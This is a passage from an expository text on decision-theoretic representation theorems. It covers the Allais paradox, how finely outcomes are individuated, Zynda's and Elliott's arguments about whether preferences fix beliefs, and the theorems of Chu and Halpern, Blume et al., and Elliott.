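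A theorem doesn't derive what the theorist builds into its domain. Suppose we want to know the bread distributor's probability for rain. We can't get it from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, because the outcomes of its lotteries don't depend on the weather. We can get it from Anscombe and Aumann's, but only by taking the chances of a roulette wheel as given. Savage's theorem doesn't use a wheel, but it requires endlessly divisible states and the assumption that a dollar is worth as much to the distributor in the rain as on a dry day. In Jeffrey's theory, the distributor ranks only what he thinks possible, but his ranking may then not determine a unique probability for rain.

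The choice of domain also includes the division into states and consequences, which is easier to overlook. Edward Elliott, in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, points out that Savage's states must not depend on what the agent does, and that his consequences must settle everything she cares about. We have to know what she cares about and which states are independent of her actions before we can write down her preferences in Savage's form, so we can't learn either from the theorem.

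### How finely should we describe outcomes?

A description of outcomes can be too coarse. *Great Expectations. Part I* (Chu and Halpern, 2003) gives an example in which Alice owns a red umbrella and a blue one. If the only consequences are getting wet and staying dry, carrying the red umbrella has the same consequence as carrying the blue one in every state. The two acts therefore have the same expected utility whatever her probabilities and utilities are, so if she prefers the red umbrella, no expected utility representation fits her preferences. This is because the consequences leave out colour, not because she is irrational.

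The same reply is available in a more famous case. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two choices, which we can present as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

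Many people prefer A to B but D to C. A and B give the same prize as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On tickets 1 to 11, A gives the same prizes as C, and B the same prizes as D. Savage's P2 therefore requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D, and independence requires the same if we treat the options as lotteries.

Someone with the usual preferences can reply that ticket 1 has different outcomes in B and D. She gets nothing in both, but in B she has also given up a sure $1 million, which is worse. Suppose that nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has 1, $5 million has 1.2, and nothing after giving up a sure million has −2. Then A has an expected utility of 1 and B has 0.89 + 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.99, while C has 0.11 and D has 0.12. Preferring A to B and D to C therefore maximises expected utility and no longer conflicts with independence.

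In Savage's theory, however, a new outcome brings new acts with it. One is the constant act that yields "nothing, having given up a sure million" on every ticket. She has to rank this act against D, even though that choice would include no sure million to give up. If the states also specify whether anyone offered her the million, the act must yield this outcome even in states where nobody did. Another new act follows B on ticket 1 and D on the rest, so it yields "nothing, having given up a sure million" if she draws ticket 1 and plain nothing if she draws ticket 50. But whether she gave up a sure million can't depend on which ticket she draws. Gaifman and Liu's version of the theorem needs only two constant acts, but it would still include this act because it is a splice. So the redescription keeps her from violating P2 only by adding acts that are impossible, like making a good six-egg omelette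 with a rotten egg.

The redescription could also make the axioms empty. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff. If we distinguish "Cardiff instead of Bangkok" from "Cardiff instead of Amsterdam", and likewise for the other cities, her three preferences are among six different outcomes and form no cycle. We could excuse any pattern of choices in this way.

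In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome proposes distinguishing two outcomes if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it is rational to mind having given up a sure million, the outcomes on ticket 1 are different and the usual preferences are consistent with independence. Otherwise, the outcomes are the same and the preferences violate independence. The traveller's preferences are still cyclic unless she has a good reason to care which city she turned down.

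Broome's principle keeps the axioms from being empty, but we have to decide which preferences are rational *before* we can apply them. So the axioms can't test only for consistency, without a judgment about what people should care about. The principle also doesn't remove the impossible acts from Savage's domain. The better the reason for distinguishing the two outcomes, the harder these acts are to avoid. Jeffrey's domain can include the new outcome more easily, because "she gets nothing, having given up a sure million" is just another proposition, and we don't have to combine it with a situation in which no million was on offer.

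A similar problem arises if we adjust utilities to fit whatever people do. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, observe that many of us will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. We could say that such people care about bargains as well as money. But if we count every habit and impulse as part of someone's utility, utility is only what remains of her preferences once we factor out her beliefs, and it is no longer interesting to learn that she maximises it.

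### Can the same preferences come from different beliefs?

Savage's theorem shows that only one *probability* function fits an agent's preferences, if she combines her beliefs and utilities by taking expected values. This is weaker than the common summary, that her preferences determine her degrees of belief. Elliott stresses that every uniqueness result depends on a rule for combining beliefs and utilities and on the kinds of belief function we allow.

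Lyle Zynda showed in 2000 how much depends on this. We can stretch and shift an agent's probabilities so that they are no longer probabilities, and then change the rule to compensate. Elliott works out the example in another paper, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, with the belief function b(E) = 9p(E) + 1. To evaluate an act, we multiply the utility of each possible consequence by the belief in the event that leads to it, subtract the utility once, and add up the results:

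Σ (b(E) · u − u).

Since b(E) − 1 = 9p(E), this sum is always nine times the expected utility, so it ranks all acts in the same order. Here are both descriptions of the distributor when his probability for rain is 0.58:

| | Expected utility | Zynda's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in rain | 0.58 | 6.22 |
| Belief in no rain | 0.42 | 4.78 |
| Belief in "rain or no rain" | 1 | 10 |
| Value of ordering 800 | 21.10 | 189.90 |
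| Value of ordering 700 | 21.00 | 189.00 |
| Value of ordering 900 | 20.99 | 188.91 |

The alternative beliefs are not additive, because 6.22 and 4.78 add up to 11, not 10. Adding acts to the domain would not help us choose between the two descriptions, since they match on every possible act.

Meacham and Weisberg think examples like this show that an agent can be representable as an expected-utility maximiser without being one. A bank machine can be represented as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but it isn't one. Or suppose Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility, and then acquires Moriarty's beliefs and utilities while keeping his own preferences. A representation theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although they no longer describe his mind.

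The gap matters for the argument that rational agents maximise expected utility. Even if everyone's preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, it follows at most that everyone ought to be *representable* as a maximiser. Meacham and Weisberg imagine a man who wants nothing more than to drink the whisky in front of him but pours it down the sink. If he only has to be representable as a maximiser, he has done nothing wrong, because some puritan who maximises expected utility would do the same.

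To close the gap, we need the premise that whenever a theorem assigns someone a probability function and a utility function, those functions describe her actual beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg find no good way to defend it. As an empirical claim it lacks evidence, because real people reliably violate the axioms and we have never studied anyone who satisfies them all. If the premise is true by definition, then anyone who has beliefs and utilities in the defined sense already maximises expected utility, so nobody to whom the norm of maximising it applies could break it. The weaker claim that people should act *as if* they maximised expected utility adds almost nothing to the demand that their preferences satisfy the axioms, so we wouldn't need a theorem to reach it. Meacham and Weisberg also doubt the form of the argument. For example, if someone ought to wear a seat belt, and would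 drive faster with one on, it doesn't follow that she ought to drive faster.

David Christensen tried to do without the disputed premise by adding a norm. If an agent is more confident of one event than of another, she ought to prefer winning a prize on the first event to winning the same prize on the second. This links her preferences to her actual beliefs, but only to how she ranks events by confidence. Meacham and Weisberg point out that any belief function that ranks events in the same order as the probabilities p satisfies the norm equally well. One of their examples is 1/(1 − p) − 2, which assigns −1 to an impossible event, 0 to an event with an even chance and infinity to a certain one.

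Zynda's response was that such functions all describe the same state of mind, and that only what they have in common is real. Readers usually take him to mean that beliefs have an order and nothing more. In that case, we can say the distributor thinks rain more likely than not, but not that he thinks it much more likely than a flood. Meacham and Weisberg object that such differences affect how people choose. Someone offered a prize either if 2 + 2 = 4 or if a certain politician is an alien can choose at once. If each prize instead depends on a different politician being an alien, she needs some thought, presumably because her degrees of belief are so close.

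### When do two descriptions say the same thing?

Elliott accepts that Zynda's two descriptions are equivalent but denies that this leaves only an ordering of beliefs. He compares belief with length. A 2-metre rod laid end to end with a 3-metre rod gives a length of 5 metres. We could instead record each length as a power of ten, so that the rods measure 100 and 1,000 and the result measures 100,000. We would then have to multiply lengths instead of adding them, and rewrite the laws of physics to match. Both scales contain the information that one rod is 1.5 times as long as the other. Addition works on only the first scale, but it doesn't follow that adding lengths in metres is meaningless.

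The comparison suggests a test for when two decision theories have the same structure. We translate each component, such as beliefs or utilities, separately and by a fixed rule, so that equal numbers always have equal translations. We then check that *every* combination of beliefs and utilities, not just one agent's, leads to the same preferences before and after translation. Zynda's example passes because a probability of x always becomes 9x + 1, utilities stay the same, and the new rule gives any agent the same preferences as the old one. Replacing each probability x with 10 to the power x also passes, if we multiply where we used to add.

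For some other descriptions of the same preferences, no fixed rule translates the utilities in one into the utilities in the other. The patient who finds bets on and against the success of her operation equally good may think the two outcomes equally likely, or she may expect failure but value prizes more after a success. Only the second description gives the same prize a different utility depending on how the operation goes. Elliott concludes that the two descriptions attribute different states of mind to her, although no preference between acts could reveal which is correct.

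Attitudes to risk are harder to classify. Suppose the distributor's beliefs are the squares of his probabilities, about 0.34 for rain and 0.18 for no rain, and his attitude to risk makes him take the square root of a belief before using it in a decision. Ordering 800 loaves guarantees at least $19 and pays $5 more if it stays dry, so its value is 19 + √0.1764 × 5 = 21.10, the same as before.

In theories of this kind, the attitude to risk is a separate component that could have been different while his beliefs stayed the same, so this is not just another change of scale. Describing him as cautious in his beliefs and bold in his choices normally attributes a different psychology to him than describing him as having neither trait. Elliott allows another reading, on which the squared beliefs and the attitude to risk are together one way of realising what ordinary theory calls his probabilities.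 Even on that reading, the squared numbers alone represent only part of what his probabilities represent.

Elliott's account partly closes the gap that Meacham and Weisberg found. Someone who defends probabilistic beliefs no longer has to rule out Zynda's alternative, because it isn't a rival. She still has to rule out the squared beliefs and the patient's hidden pessimism, and she can't do so from preferences alone. Elliott agrees, because he holds that beliefs are real states that help cause preferences, and that having them takes more than having the right preferences. A theorist who regards probabilities as only a summary of preferences will say all these descriptions are equivalent. For her there is no gap, but she can't then explain someone's preferences by that person's beliefs.

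### Representing every preference relation

The standard theorems make assumptions about the domain that most real agents don't satisfy, so several theorists have tried to assume less. Chu and Halpern go furthest, letting beliefs and utilities be objects of any kind, such as "likely" and "terrible", and replacing multiplication and addition with other ways of combining them. They prove that every preference relation on acts with finitely many possible consequences then has what they call a generalised expected utility representation. The set of acts need not include constant acts, and the preferences may be incomplete or cyclic.

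The proof is short. We let each consequence be its own utility and each event its own degree of belief. We pair beliefs with utilities instead of multiplying them, and collect the pairs in a set instead of adding them. The value of ordering 800 loaves is then the set containing "$19 if it rains" and "$24 if it does not", which just describes that act. We stipulate that one act's value is at least as high as another's exactly when the agent weakly prefers the first act to the second.

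A representation of this kind can't justify anything. The traveller with cyclic preferences has one too, so telling someone to maximise generalised expected utility rules out no preferences. The representation isn't unique either, even for an agent who satisfies all of Savage's axioms. Her probability function is unique if we insist on ordinary numbers, addition and multiplication, but she has many other representations if we don't.

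Chu and Halpern treat this generality as a starting point, from which we can add restrictions one at a time and see how each affects preferences. They match each of Savage's first six postulates with a condition on how values combine and compare, though some of these matches hold only if the beliefs and the set of acts meet certain requirements. For example, preferences are transitive exactly when the relation "at least as high as" is transitive among the values of acts.

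The framework also makes it easy to compare rules. The distributor who wavers between two probabilities for rain can value each order by its pair of expected utilities, which is (21.00, 21.00) for 700 loaves and (21.09, 20.90) for 900. If one pair is at least as high as another only when both its numbers are, he cannot rank these orders, as in Bewley's theory. If he compares only the lower number in each pair, he prefers 700 loaves. His beliefs and utilities are the same under both rules, but only the second rule makes his preferences complete.

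### States built from descriptions

Chu and Halpern still take states and consequences as given. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, argue that people facing real choices aren't given either. People choose between things they can describe, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM" or "if the broker recommends IBM, buy IBM, and otherwise buy Google". The prospects in their theory are these descriptions, which are built from a finite set of basic choices and yes-or-no tests using "if … then … else". The theorem constructs a set of states, a set of outcomes, probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences over these descriptions.

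One advantage is that the domain can contain two descriptions of what other people would call the same act. In an experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the operation and 34 are alive after five years, while of 100 who have radiation, all survive the treatment and 22 are alive after five years. In this group, 18% preferred radiation. Others read the same figures as numbers of deaths, and 44% of them preferred radiation.

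Savage's domain cannot represent a preference that depends on whether a choice is described with "90 of 100 survive" or "10 of 100 die", because both wordings describe the same function from states to consequences. In the new theory, the two statements are separate tests. Unless the agent takes it as obvious that they always have the same answer, the states constructed in the theorem may include some in which the answers differ, and her preferences can depend on the wording and still satisfy all the axioms. If she does take it as obvious, she must be indifferent between choices that differ only in the wording.

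The domain is also small, because without randomisation the basic choices and tests generate only finitely many prospects that the agent has to distinguish. On a finite domain, as with the five horses, simple axioms are not enough. Blume and colleagues illustrate this with two states and three outcomes, where (1, 2) is the act that yields outcome 1 in the first state and outcome 2 in the second. Their agent prefers (1, 2) to (2, 1), (2, 3) to (3, 2), and (3, 1) to (1, 3). In each state, the three acts she prefers yield outcomes 1, 2 and 3 once each, and so do the three she rejects, so no probabilities and utilities fit her preferences. Yet she can extend these preferences to a complete, transitive ranking of all nine acts in which her preference between two acts never depends on a state where both yield the same outcome. To exclude such cases, the theory assumes cancellation conditions of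 every length, which are as hard to defend as Scott's.

The theorem doesn't require completeness, though representing an incomplete ranking may take a set of probabilities or a set of utilities. The loss of uniqueness is more serious. Since the outcomes aren't fixed in advance, we can describe them as finely as we like, for example by including in each outcome the state in which it occurs. We can then offset a change in a state's probability by changing the utilities of its outcomes, as in the patient's case. Preferences alone therefore can't determine how probable the agent thinks a state is, except perhaps when that probability is zero.

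The theorem has less normative force as well. We can use it to criticise someone for treating two descriptions differently only if she already accepts that they are equivalent. If she hasn't noticed that 90 survivors out of 100 means 10 deaths, her preferences count as consistent. That is a reasonable way to describe the people in the experiment, but most people who want a standard of rational choice will want one by which those people made a mistake.

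### A theorem for irrational agents

Elliott's theorem for frequently irrational agents instead follows Ramsey in restricting the domain to outcomes and two-outcome gambles, and assumes nothing about the agent's other preferences. Each outcome of a gamble must, in the agent's view, imply the condition under which she gets it. For instance, a gamble on the sixth egg being good can have "a six-egg omelette that includes the good sixth egg" as an outcome, which avoids the impossible omelette.

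The method first finds propositions that she considers as likely as not and uses gambles on them to measure utility. Her degree of belief in any other proposition P depends on where a gamble on P lies between its two outcomes:

belief in P = (U(gamble) − U(worse outcome)) / (U(better outcome) − U(worse outcome)).

Suppose a gamble gives an agent the better of two outcomes if P is true and the worse one if P is false. If the worse outcome has a utility of 0, the better one has 1 and the gamble has 0.75, her degree of belief in P is 0.75. An axiom ensures that this number is the same whichever better and worse outcomes we use. Her degrees of belief are then unique, and her utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

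These degrees of belief need not be probabilities. The beliefs in a proposition and its negation must add up to 1, but there are few other restrictions. In one of Elliott's examples, the agent's belief in P is 0.75 and her belief in "P or Q" is only 0.25. An agent may also be less than certain of a logical truth if she doesn't recognise it as one.

The theorem therefore keeps the uniqueness that Blume and colleagues lose, but it can't support an argument that beliefs *ought* to be probabilities, because someone whose beliefs are nothing like probabilities can satisfy all the axioms. Elliott instead wants to find out how much ordinary people's preferences reveal about their beliefs. The weak restrictions help with this because they avoid Meacham and Weisberg's complaint that the standard theorems apply only to agents unlike us.

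The theorem still makes large assumptions. The basic version requires complete preferences over the outcomes and gambles, which Elliott himself finds implausible for many ordinary agents. It also requires exact utilities for every gamble and no special attitude to risk. We must know in advance which propositions the agent has beliefs about and which implications she accepts, although her preferences can help us check the implications. The formula gives her actual degrees of belief only if she values these simple gambles at their expected utility. This is a weaker assumption than that she always maximises expected utility, but it is an empirical claim about her psychology, which the theorem can't establish.
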